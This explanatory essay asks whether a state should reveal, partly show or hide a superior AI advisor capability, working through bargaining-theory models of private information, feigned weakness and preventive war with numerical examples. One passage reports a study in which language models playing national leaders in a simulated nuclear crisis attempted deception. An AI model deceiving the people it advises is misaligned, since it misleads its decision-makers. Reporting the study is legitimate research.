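# Whether to reveal a decisive AI advisor advantage to deter rivals

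## What an AI advisor advantage is and why a state might show it or hide it

An AI advisor is an AI system that leaders or commanders consult for forecasts, plans and judgements, while people make the decisions. A state has an advisor advantage when its AI advisors are better than its rival's and so improve the results it can expect in bargaining or war. The state must then decide how much to reveal. Showing the advantage might deter the rival by making it expect to lose if it acts. It might also help the rival catch up, or frighten it into attacking early. Governments have faced similar, though less unusual, choices over stealth aircraft and codebreaking.

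### What AI advisors do for a government

Outsiders can measure an AI advisor's forecasting better than its other work. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the leading AI systems level with, but not clearly ahead of, superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of predicting events. A government could ask such a system whether a blockade would hold or an ally would leave a coalition.

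A modest gain in planning depth may produce a sudden jump in what a state can do. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a planner's horizon as the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably work out the consequences. Many military operations contain traps, moves that look attractive but turn bad several decisions later. If only one side's horizon reaches past that point, it can set traps that its opponent cannot avoid. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a different benefit. AI analysts could work through millions of scenarios and give leaders a map of the ways a crisis might escalate, which may be worth more than any single prediction.

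Advisors could also help leaders read an opponent. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis and found that they reasoned about the adversary's beliefs, anticipated its actions and attempted deception. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which the US European Command feeds a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for deterrent options. The paper warns that models at the time invented facts and left things out, and that interpreting an adversary's intentions requires human insight.

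A small experiment suggests that a stronger AI model can negotiate better terms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained with one another over the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In two of four parallel runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. However, the agents closed deals without consulting anyone, so they did more than advise, and trading belongings among coworkers is very different from negotiating a border dispute.

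### How large the advantage could be

Writers on AI and security often use the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean enough superiority for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. An advisor advantage could be much smaller than that and still turn a probable defeat into a probable victory in one war.

Even this will probably be uncommon. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts AI advantages into decisive, substantial, negligible and counterproductive. It expects few decisive ones, because there are bottlenecks outside AI, adversaries respond, and leads in AI may be small and brief. The bottlenecks greatly limit what an advisor can achieve, since even a brilliant plan needs ships, ammunition and officers willing to follow it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary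 of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a diner at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that because war is competitive, militaries respond in ways that leave even a perfect intelligence few easy strategic victories.

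It is safer to think of better advice as shifting the odds. How far it shifts them is hard to say, but reasoning about whether to reveal the advantage requires only a number for the odds.

### Why a hidden advantage can lead to war

Political scientists often treat war as failed bargaining. Fighting destroys lives and resources, so some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than a war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) says one reason rational leaders may miss that division is private information, meaning that one side knows something about its own strength or intentions that the other does not.

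Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and one of them, the leader, has much better AI advisors. Each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The rival underestimates the leader's advisors and believes it would win a war with probability 0.6. It therefore expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting and insists on a share of at least 0.5. Its true chance is 0.3, and the leader knows this. The leader expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it will give up at most 0.4. No share satisfies both states, so they fight.

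Now suppose the rival learns the truth. This changes only the rival's estimate, not the leader's strength. The rival now expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so any share between 0.2 and 0.4 suits both sides. If they settle on 0.3, each ends up 0.1 better off than war would have left it.

The rival's estimate of its own chance of winning doesn't have to become accurate, either. The leader is willing to give 0.4, and the rival will accept that once its estimate is 0.5 or lower. The leader can avoid the war by moving the estimate from 0.6 to just under 0.5, without proving the full extent of its lead.

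Proof may change the true odds as well as the rival's beliefs. Suppose the rival learns enough from the leader's evidence to raise its real chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. Each side would then expect 0.4 from war, so the rival would accept nothing less than 0.4 and the leader could keep at most 0.6. The leader expected the same 0.6 from fighting with its secret intact, so it has no selfish reason to reveal the evidence, even though doing so would prevent the war. If the evidence raised the rival's chance only to 0.4, the rival might settle for as little as 0.3 and the leader could come out ahead. The choice that best serves the leader can therefore differ from the choice that most lowers the risk of war, and how much they differ depends on how much the rival learns from the evidence.

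### Three choices and three costs

Under disclosure, the state gives the rival credible evidence of how large the advantage is and how it works. In a partial demonstration, the state gives credible evidence that an advantage exists but does not reveal how it works or how far it goes. Under ambiguity, the state deliberately leaves the rival unsure whether there is an advantage, or how large it is. Complete concealment, where the rival suspects nothing, is hardly possible for a country whose AI companies sell their models to the public.

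Showing the advantage has three main drawbacks, one of which is that rivals may imitate it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, points out that a state with a technological edge may be unable to use it on a small scale without giving its adversaries a chance to learn and respond. With AI advisors, a rival that already has good models might only need to learn that a particular method works, such as rehearsing a negotiation thousands of times in simulation, to know where to put its effort.

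A rival may also take countermeasures, which are changes that cancel or reduce the advantage. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, observe that a clandestine capability loses much of its effect once the rival understands it, whereas a new tank or missile still functions. Their example is an alleged American ability to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means, which North Korea could defeat by fixing the flaws that the ability exploits. A rival might counter an AI advisor by feeding it false information or by behaving less predictably. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, argues that a state cannot make a credible threat from a capability that depends on secrecy, because communicating the threat lets the target prepare. He also argues that deterrence becomes more likely to fail if AI adds to a state's power without reducing its rival's uncertainty.

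The most serious risk of revealing an advantage is a preventive strike, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The risk arises from a commitment problem, the inability of a state to bind itself now not to exploit greater power later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it were evident that the rival's leading AIs were improving explosively. Demonstrating an AI advisor advantage could give rivals such evidence.

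A state is most likely to keep an advantage after revealing it if rivals cannot copy or blunt it, but such an advantage may also alarm them the most. A rival that expects to copy the advantage within a year, or to blunt it, has a reason to wait, while one that sees no prospect of either has more reason to strike while it can.

### How an advisor differs from a missile

Much of the thinking about showing strength assumes that there is something to see. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. Even countable strength can mislead. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* mentions reports that the Soviet Union flew the same fighters past a parade twice to make its air force look larger. A state can't put an AI advisor on display in this way. A rival can count data centres, and Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output of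 a given quality a country can sustain, but such a figure would measure capacity and be of little use in judging whether the advice is good.

The quality of advice shows only in its results, which are hard to interpret. A forecaster who gets every question right may have had easy questions, so, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, the only way to judge forecasters is to compare them with one another. Even these comparisons can be disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim of parity between AI and human forecasters on ForecastBench because the human scores come from a single round in 2024, though the firm has its own superforecasters and so an interest in the answer. The record of a secret government system will be even more open to dispute, because its questions and scores are not public.

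A rival may also fail to notice an advantage that is being used against it. The people in Anthropic's market rated deals made by the weaker and stronger models as about equally fair (4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale). Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. A government that keeps losing small disputes to a better-advised neighbour might likewise blame bad luck, so the neighbour cannot count on its successes to deter anyone.

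Advice may also lose its value when the other side knows it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which concerns professional advisors whose clients also consult a chatbot, notes that anyone can often anticipate or reproduce a widely available system's output by asking it the same question. A rival with access to the leader's model could likewise ask it what it would recommend in the leader's position. This would work much less well against a specially trained model that draws on secret intelligence. A government may therefore have more reason to protect which model it uses, and what information goes into it, than the fact that it uses one.

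### Existence, quality and advice

A state could show that its advisor exists, how good it is, or what it recommends. These reveal very different amounts.

The advisor's existence is the easiest thing to show and does the least to deter. Most governments will assume that a technologically advanced rival consults AI, but they won't know from this whether their chance of winning is 0.6 or 0.3. The assumption can still change how they act, sometimes in ways that hurt the state with the advisor. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs a game in which an AI system can privately tell a defender the true state of affairs. The attacker expects the defender to be well informed and chooses a different move, which leaves the defender worse off than it would have been without the AI. This proves only that such situations are possible, but it does mean that a state should not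 assume that letting others know about its advisor is harmless.

In the bargaining example, the rival would change its estimate because of the advisor's quality. In a partial demonstration, a state might show that quality through a record of past forecasts or a convincing win in an exercise, without revealing how the system works. A rival that learns how far ahead the leader can plan also has less reason to set traps. But a government convinced that its opponent out-thinks it might suspect that every reasonable offer is bait, which would make it harder to reach the settlement that the demonstration was supposed to make possible.

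The advice itself would be the most persuasive evidence, but usually also the most damaging to reveal, since the rival can prepare against any plan it has seen. Japan faced this difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Japanese leaders had better intelligence and a better strategy than the Russians realised, but explaining how they meant to win might have made winning less likely. Releasing recommendations from past crises would be less damaging, although it could still expose what information the advisor had and what it focused on.

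Very little published work addresses this subject directly. Pruet and colleagues ask when releasing information about clandestine capabilities is stabilising, but call the question "a difficult one" and do not pursue it. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, which grew out of a ten-week student project, comes closer. It argues that better prediction does not necessarily leave states with fewer secrets, because they respond by creating new uncertainty, and that they tend to publicise defensive uses of prediction and hide offensive ones. Other work covers related subjects. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on the race to build human-level AI, and Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* studies when states reveal disruptive military capabilities in general.

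Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other hidden advantages, such as stealth, submarine tracking and codebreaking. It probably applies best where an advisor's edge rests on one particular secret, like a plan or a source inside the rival's government, and less well where the edge is better judgement overall. When the Soviet Union learned in the Cold War that the United States could track its missile submarines, it could start making them quieter, but a government that learns its opponent has better judgement has no equally obvious fix.

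## Formal models of hiding and showing strength

Any government can claim that its AI advisors are superb, so the claim alone should persuade nobody. Fearon argues that private information cannot cause a war by itself, because both states could gain by sharing what they know and settling. The obstacle is that each also wants a larger share of whatever is in dispute, and looking stronger is a way to get it, so weak states have a reason to bluff.

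Fearon uses a simple game to show how the incentive to bluff makes announcements uninformative. One state decides how much of a disputed territory to seize, and its opponent can first announce how hard it would resist. Suppose the first state seized less whenever it heard a tough announcement. Every opponent, weak or strong, would then make one, and the first state would learn nothing from it. So it seizes the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if the opponent had said nothing. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier Germany's secretary of state had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

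A state can make its claims more believable by doing things a weaker state might be unwilling to do, such as building weapons, mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation at home. But the signals that best separate strong states from weak ones, such as mobilisation, often carry a risk of war themselves. Fearon concludes that such costly signals do not in general remove the danger of war and may even add to it.

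### When free proof brings peace

Things look much better if a state can simply prove its strength. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that start with no secrets, choose how heavily to arm, and then bargain. Each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though the guessing creates a risk of war. But when Meirowitz and Sartori allow states to reveal their strength perfectly, the result is a peaceful equilibrium, as Lindsey (2015) notes in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone.)

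To see why a strong state would use such proof, suppose that a state's chance of winning a war is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely, and that its rival can't tell which. Suppose also that war would harm both sides equally and that they split the benefit of avoiding it equally, so that a state's share in a settlement equals its chance of winning. If every state stays silent, the rival treats each as average and offers 0.5. The strongest does better by proving its strength and taking 0.7. The remaining silent states average only 0.4, so the middle one proves its strength too. Only the weakest then has any reason to stay silent, so the rival can infer every state's strength. No state can bluff, and the two sides have no reason to fight.

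History has a few examples of this sort of proof, including one that Lindsey describes. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Union garrison under John Wilder held the town of Munfordville, Kentucky, and had already beaten off one Confederate attack. A Confederate army of about 24,000 then arrived and demanded his surrender. Wilder had heard such claims before and refused to give up unless he knew for certain that resistance was hopeless. He argued that if the army was as large as its officers said, they could let him see it. The Confederate general Simon Buckner took him along the lines, and Wilder counted the guns and surrendered without another battle. In 1887, Bismarck similarly showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations and pushed Russia into accepting his terms.

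The proof did not help the other side much in either case. Wilder could do nothing with his count of the guns because he was already surrounded, and Russia could not undo the Austrian alliance by reading the treaty. The proof changed what the other side believed about its chances but barely changed the chances themselves. If Buckner's strength had depended on a plan to cross the river at night, showing Wilder the preparations could have helped him counter it.

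### Feigning weakness

Fearon briefly mentions that a state may also hide its strength because revealing it would leave the state vulnerable or spoil a first strike. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models this motive, starting from China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to stop American forces from unifying Korea, and a visible mobilisation might have deterred them. Instead it secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. The men hid by day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when aircraft appeared. In late November the American command still estimated the Chinese force at no more than about 70,000, and its offensive met a massive counterattack. Slantchev argues that China hid its troops because a public mobilisation would have exposed them to air attack if deterrence had failed.

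In his model, a challenger knows whether it is weak or strong and makes a single demand. The rival accepts or rejects the demand, and if it rejects, it decides whether to pay for extra arms before the fighting starts. Suppose the weak challenger would win with probability 0.40 against an unprepared rival and 0.35 against a prepared one, while the strong challenger would win with probability 0.80 and 0.50. If arming costs the rival 0.10, it is not worthwhile against the weak challenger, whose chances it cuts by only 0.05, but it is against the strong one, whose chances it cuts by 0.30. The rival will arm if it thinks the probability that the challenger is strong is above 0.2.

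A strong challenger must therefore choose between looking strong to get a better deal and looking weak to face an unprepared enemy. Suppose that half of all challengers are strong and that war itself reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. In equilibrium, the weak challenger asks for 0.58 of the prize, and the rival agrees. The strong challenger usually asks for 0.70. The rival rejects that demand 40% of the time, and then it arms and fights. But a quarter of the time, the strong challenger copies the weak one and asks for 0.58.

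In this example, the strong challenger feigns weakness by making a modest demand, which never leads to war. But if the two sides' war costs add up to less than 0.02, the strong challenger would rather fight even a prepared rival than settle for the modest demand. It will then feign weakness only if the rival might refuse and go to war unprepared. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war through false optimism.

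Surprisingly, in his model, the more a strong state would gain from catching its rival unprepared, the less often it feigns weakness. If the strong challenger's chance of beating an unprepared rival rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the rival starts arming when it sees a one-in-seven chance that a seemingly weak challenger is strong, instead of one in five. The strong challenger then feigns weakness a sixth of the time instead of a quarter. Similarly, a government that feared being badly outplanned by an opponent's AI advisor might take precautions on slight evidence, which would leave the opponent with less to gain from hiding its advantage.

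Slantchev's model doesn't let the strong challenger prove its strength without losing anything by it. Lindsey points out that if it could, it would do so and collect the larger share, and there would be no war. In the example above, it could demand 0.70 and get it every time.

### Keeping secrets when proof is free

In Lindsey's own model, the strong state has free and completely credible proof of its strength, but war still occurs. The result differs because the state is hiding a different kind of strength. In the models above, it hides how much force it has, and more force improves its chances whatever its opponent does. In Lindsey's, both sides know the balance of forces, but one side hides how good its alternative plan is.

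The side with the secret, here called the attacker, can use a direct or an indirect plan. The defender prepares against one without knowing which is coming. The attacker's chance of winning depends on three quantities: p is the overall balance of forces, a is the fraction of that chance left when the defender guards against the right plan, and b is the quality of the indirect plan compared with the direct one. Only the attacker knows b. A strong attacker's indirect plan is worth using even if the defender expects it, which Lindsey represents as b = 1/a. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.7, b is about 1.43, and the strong attacker's chances of winning are as follows.

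| | Defender guards against the direct plan | Defender guards against the indirect plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses the direct plan | ap = 0.35 | p = 0.50 |
| Attacker uses the indirect plan | bp = 0.71 | abp = 0.50 |

If the attacker reveals its secret, the defender will guard against the indirect plan and the attacker would win half the time, so they settle peacefully and the attacker gets a share of 0.50. If the attacker keeps the secret and the defender is guarding against the direct plan, the attacker wins with probability 0.71 but suffers losses from war. With the defender held to this wrong defence, hiding is better for the attacker whenever those losses are less than 0.21.

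A real defender would guard against each plan some of the time and consider what an attack reveals about the attacker. If only strong attackers fought, an attack would reveal that the attacker was strong. Lindsey proves that war can happen only if weak attackers, whose indirect plan is worse than their direct one, sometimes fight too. A weak attacker gets a poor deal if it admits its weakness, but it may win a war if the defender is guarding against an indirect plan that the attacker doesn't really have.

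These complications reduce the danger but don't remove it. With the numbers above and a defender free to choose, war is possible only if it lowers each side's payoff by less than about 0.09. If it lowers each payoff by 0.05, and one attacker in ten is strong and the rest are weak, the defender guards against the direct plan two-thirds of the time. Every strong attacker hides its plan and fights, expecting 0.59 after war losses instead of the 0.50 it could have had by talking. About one weak attacker in six does the same, and 24% of disputes end in war even though proof is free.

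The defender could prevent all of this by making an offer generous enough that even a weak attacker would prefer it to fighting, but when strong attackers are rare, it would rather risk war. If a quarter of attackers were strong, an offer of 0.45 would be worth making. Weak attackers would accept it, and strong ones, with nobody left to hide among, would reveal themselves, so there would be no war. A rival's suspicion can thus prevent war in this model, although strong attackers still have to disclose their plan to get their full share. Lindsey also finds that war is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable, because defenders make generous offers when it is worth a great deal and attackers have no reason to keep their secrets when it is worth little.

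His main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq knew roughly how many troops the United States had sent, and both sides expected a direct assault on Kuwait to cause about 10,000 American casualties, which Iraq hoped would be too many. American planners had instead prepared a "left hook" through the western desert, which they expected to cause 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. They could have proved the plan feasible with little more than a phone call, because Iraqi agents could have bought satellite navigation receivers from ordinary shops and Iraqi commanders could have driven a few vehicles over the ground. But Iraq would then have moved its best forces, which stayed in Kuwait, with more than 80,000 soldiers along the beaches. The case fits the model well, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy caused the war, since governments seldom reveal their war plans whatever the state of the bargaining.

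Lindsey's other case, from 1756, shows how overestimating an enemy can lead to war. Britain believed that France was about to invade across the Channel and kept a stronger fleet at home than it needed. France had no troop transports in its Channel ports, but it kept pretending to prepare an invasion while it got ready to take the British island of Minorca. Overestimating French strength apparently didn't make the British government more willing to compromise, and it left Minorca poorly defended. Similarly, a state that exaggerated its AI advantage might be trying to draw its rival's attention to the wrong place, and the rival's fear would not necessarily make war less likely.

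### Why an AI advisor resembles a hidden plan

Lindsey does not discuss AI, so applying his model to it is an inference, but an AI advisor's contribution looks more like his hidden plan than like a larger army. An advisor improves choices about where to move, when to wait and what to offer, rather than adding ships or missiles, and the value of such choices depends on what the other side expects. Lindsey cites a survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, in which the historian Barton Whaley found that nearly three-quarters involved surprise about the place or direction of the attack. Leaders might consult an AI on decisions of this sort.

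The comparison is weaker for an advisor that is good at everything. A chess player gains little from learning that the opponent is a grandmaster, because the grandmaster will find a good reply to whatever the player does. If an AI advisor can produce a new plan as fast as the rival can prepare for the old one, its advantage is more like the guns at Munfordville, and the state loses little by proving it. Most real advantages probably combine this kind of general skill with particular plans and sources that lose their value once exposed.

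In a single decision, a state with a secret gains by fighting if revealing the secret would lower its chance of winning by more than war would cost it, assuming both sides face equal costs and would evenly split the savings from avoiding war. War between nuclear powers is usually too costly for this condition to hold. Lindsey's model predicts no war when war is costly enough, because every attacker prefers to reveal what it has. His mechanism is more worrying in disputes that both governments expect to stay small, such as a clash over an island or a blockade, where a secret might be worth more than the fight would cost.

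Even if no rival could counter its AI advisor's skill, a state may have to disclose past advice to prove that skill, and the loss from disclosure could be substantial. The choice between Lindsey's prediction and that of Meirowitz and Sartori depends mostly on the size of this loss, which nobody outside the governments concerned can estimate.

### Ambiguity as a substitute for weapons

In Slantchev's and Lindsey's models, the state with the secret already has its strength and decides only what to do with it. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a state still deciding whether to acquire that strength. They had in mind countries like Iraq and Israel, which left others unsure about their weapons of mass destruction. In their model, a small power may try to build such weapons, and a big power that already has them decides whether to attack. The small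 power can admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost very little.

The inspectors can establish whether the small power has weapons, but not what it intends to do with them. There is a small chance that its leader is "crazy", the model's term for someone who might pass weapons to terrorists. The big power's leader may be a hawk, who always attacks; a dove, who never does; or an opportunist, who attacks an unarmed small power but is deterred by one that is armed and probably normal.

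If nothing is hidden, the opportunist will attack an unarmed small power, so the small power always tries to arm. Ambiguity can lead to fewer weapons, because the big power's doubts give the small power some protection and weapons are useful to it only if an attack comes anyway. Suppose a weapons programme costs 0.1, has a 50% chance of success, and would be worth 0.5 in a war. A normal leader will pay for it only if the chance of being attacked is at least 40%, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

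Unlike the strong states in the earlier example, the small power doesn't reveal its weapons once it has them, because the big power could take the revelation as a sign that the small power's leader is crazy, and attack. This risk is different from losing a secret, because the big power learns nothing that would help it win but may come to think worse of the small power's intentions. A state that showed off an AI advisor during a dispute could run into the same problem if its rival wondered why it had chosen that moment.

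Whether ambiguity makes an attack less likely depends on the model's parameter values. Ambiguity protects an unarmed small power from opportunists who would attack if they knew it was unarmed, but it also leads some of the more aggressive opportunists to attack an armed one by mistake. When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity discourages so much arming that every kind of big-power leader prefers it. When they are cheaper, some opportunists would rather have inspections and can get them by making tough demands, but the small power is then more likely to arm. The big power gains from ambiguity only if the small power would arm under full inspection.

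This argument applies only partly to a state that already has much better AI advisors, because ambiguity can't discourage it from acquiring them. It fits a weaker rival better, since a government that others suspect of having excellent AI advisors may feel less need to pay for them. AI advice also has no obvious equivalent of the perfect inspectors. Suspicion can also be dangerous. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) finds that peace prevails when military investment is fully visible, but that hidden investment can provoke preventive strikes even without conclusive evidence.

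*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Proof of strength would deter the first adversary but provoke the second, and proof of weakness would do the reverse. Staying ambiguous can therefore be the best choice, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Similarly, a government that reveals the strength of its AI advisors to deter one rival could provoke another.

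### Revealing a capability during a crisis

Jensen and colleagues are more favourable to disclosure, at least once a crisis has begun. They built a formal model at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to study when a state should reveal a secret military capability, and they identify three reasons to do so.

A state can reveal a capability as a substitute for direct military pressure, such as sending an aircraft carrier. This works when the state is much stronger than its rival and the rival doesn't realise it, because the demonstration corrects the rival's estimate. Jensen and colleagues want diplomacy and deliberate messages to accompany the demonstration, which fails if the rival misses or misreads it. That risk could be serious for AI advisors, whose quality is hard to judge from outside.

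A state can also reveal a capability to reduce the risk from a reckless opponent. In this case, the two sides are about equally strong, and the challenger is gambling because its leaders believe they are losing ground anyway. Showing them something new may make them reconsider and buy time for talks. The argument depends on knowing a good deal about the challenger's leaders. If they are gambling because they fear decline, evidence that their rival has pulled further ahead could also confirm that fear and prompt a preventive attack.

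The last reason to reveal a capability is to compensate for apparent weakness. Russia's poor performance in Ukraine lowered other countries' estimates of its army, so Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States will. This makes sense for Russia, but a rival that understands the motive should discount the display. A government that began advertising its AI advisors just after a military embarrassment would be hard to believe.

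Jensen and colleagues warn that a badly timed revelation can cause escalation or give the opponent time to develop countermeasures. Their report also mentions an older argument by the political scientist Robert Axelrod that revealing a new capability in peacetime is of little use because its greatest value would come in war. The two positions differ mainly in the state's goal, which for Axelrod is military effect once fighting has started and for Jensen and colleagues includes avoiding war.

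### Fixing the signal in advance

A government might avoid some of these problems by deciding how it will signal before it knows what it will have to say. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender that wants to show it would fight for something. Only the defender knows its resolve, meaning how much it values the thing in dispute. Both sides know the defender's chance of winning, so the paper is not about capability.

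Normally a resolved defender has to spend enough to deter unresolved defenders from imitating it. In one of the paper's examples, the object is worth 0.8 to an unresolved defender, and 40% of challengers would stay away if they were sure of a fight. Passing for resolved is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the unresolved defender, and the resolved one has to spend that much on exercises or deployments to be believed. But if the defender commits beforehand, by law for instance, to a rule that sets which action it takes at each level of resolve, it can no longer cheat. The actions then only have to look different, so the cheapest one available is enough, and in the example it costs 0.1.

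When the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the best rule is for a resolved defender to do nothing and an unresolved one to pay for the small signal, which reverses the signal's usual meaning. This saves money because the defender will seldom have to pay.

The rule makes signalling less costly, but war is no less likely than with ordinary costly signals. It never leads to more war than public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, and sometimes leads to less. Such threats, if large enough, can force a government to fight when it would otherwise back down. Smaller threats leave room for bluffing, so challengers sometimes resist a threat they think is a bluff and face a defender who is willing to fight. Sawada and colleagues cite DEFCON, the American system that ties levels of threat to preset levels of military readiness, as an existing step towards such a rule.

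Applying this to AI advisors takes some guesswork. A government could commit to publishing its advisors' forecasting scores every year, before knowing whether they would be good. Publication would then look less like a threat timed for a crisis, and a missing report would be informative. But in the paper's model, a signal changes only what the challenger believes. If the scores helped a rival improve its own AI or find the advisor's blind spots, they would also change the odds of winning, and publishing them might harm the government even if it were the easiest signal to send.

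### Where the models disagree

Suppose a strong state can prove its strength to a rival that underestimates it, without spending any resources. The reasoning behind Meirowitz and Sartori's peaceful result implies that the state offers the proof and there is no war. In Lindsey's model, the state may prefer to fight if the proof would reveal too much. The models' predictions therefore differ only when war would bring small losses and the advantage would not survive exposure.

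Silence also means different things in these models. Where proof is free and harmless, a state that offers none must be weak. In Slantchev's model, a modest demand may come from a strong state that hopes to be underestimated, and in Lindsey's, a state that attacks without first making a serious demand may be either strong or weak. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, silence can itself deter. A rival that misread a government's silence about its AI could easily attack a stronger state by mistake, or arm against a threat that didn't exist.

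The models help least with partial demonstrations, because Lindsey's attacker reveals everything or nothing, and so do the inspectors in Baliga and Sjöström. Their reasoning still suggests different effects. In Lindsey's example, a defender that thought its opponent was fairly likely to be strong made an offer that prevented war. A demonstration that raised suspicion without exposing a plan might prompt such an offer, although peace in his model also depends on strong attackers then revealing their plans. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the same demonstration could be harmful if it made the rival more worried about the state's intentions than impressed by its strength. A partial demonstration therefore looks most promising when the rival doubts a state's ability but is fairly confident about its aims.

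## Formal models and expert arguments on preventive attack

In the bargaining examples so far, the leader's strength stays the same unless its rival learns how to counter it. But AI advisors may keep improving for years, and a rival that sees proof of an advantage will wonder how much larger it will become. The proof may then provoke a preventive strike instead of deterring a challenge.

### Why a shift in power can cause war

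Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is the standard account of preventive attack and the commitment problem behind it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites it as a classic example of how a shift in power can make bargaining fail and lead to war, even when both states have complete information.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as a year. The leader's AI advisors are improving, so its rival's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but will be 0.2 from the next period on. A war settles the dispute permanently and reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1 in every period. If the rival fights now, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in this period and in each later one. If it waits, a later war will be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period, so the leader will have no reason to offer it more than that.

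The leader can give the rival at most this period's entire prize today. If N later periods count as much as the present one, waiting gives the rival 1 + 0.1N and fighting gives it 0.4 + 0.4N, so the rival prefers to fight when N is greater than two. With ten later periods, it expects 4.4 from fighting and 2.0 from waiting.

The attack leaves both sides worse off. If war does them equal damage, the leader also expects 4.4 from fighting, whereas an equal split in all eleven periods would give each side 5.5. The leader would gladly promise that split, but once its advisors had improved, it could cut the rival's share to 0.1, and the rival could do no better by going to war. The rival foresees this, so it attacks before the advisors improve.

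If the rival had believed its chance of winning would stay at 0.5, it would have expected at least 0.4 in every period without a war, so it would have had no reason to start one. Proof that the leader's advisors were improving would therefore cause the war. In this model, unlike in Lindsey's, revealing strength can be disastrous even if the rival learns nothing it can use.

The proof doesn't have to be conclusive, either. Suppose the rival is unsure whether the shift will happen, and expects 0.4 per period if it doesn't. If there are ten later periods and the rival is offered all of today's prize, it does better by fighting whenever it puts the chance of the shift above 0.2. A hint that raised its estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 would be enough to make fighting the better choice.

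A slow shift is much less dangerous than a sudden one. If the rival's chance of winning fell by 0.03 in each of the ten later periods, the leader could keep the peace by giving the rival 0.7 of the prize at first and slightly less in each later period. With the sudden fall, the leader would have to give the rival 3.4 today, but the whole prize is worth only 1. AI advisors could plausibly produce sudden falls, given the jumps in planning ability that Pruet and colleagues describe.

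### Finished and growing advantages

A preventive strike makes sense only if it can stop the leader's advantage. If the leader's advisors had already cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.2, and no attack could raise it, the rival would expect 0.1 per period from war and would settle for a share that small. Proof that the advantage is complete therefore lowers what the rival demands, but if the advantage is still growing, revealing it may convince the rival that it has little time left to act.

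Rivals may find it hard to tell which kind of advantage they face. An advisor is software, so an attack on data centres might leave copies intact elsewhere. The attack could still limit how many problems the advisor can work on and delay the training of its successor.

A state's advantage from an AI advisor can keep growing after the advisor is finished, as its armed forces learn to use it. Karl Mueller, in Perry World House's 2025 collection on the race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), assumes that economies, militaries and national leaders would need more than a few years to absorb the technology. A government that revealed a brilliant new advisor immediately would give its rival a rough idea of how much time remained to act. Waiting until the armed forces had absorbed the advice would reduce this risk, but the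 advisor would deter nobody in the meantime.

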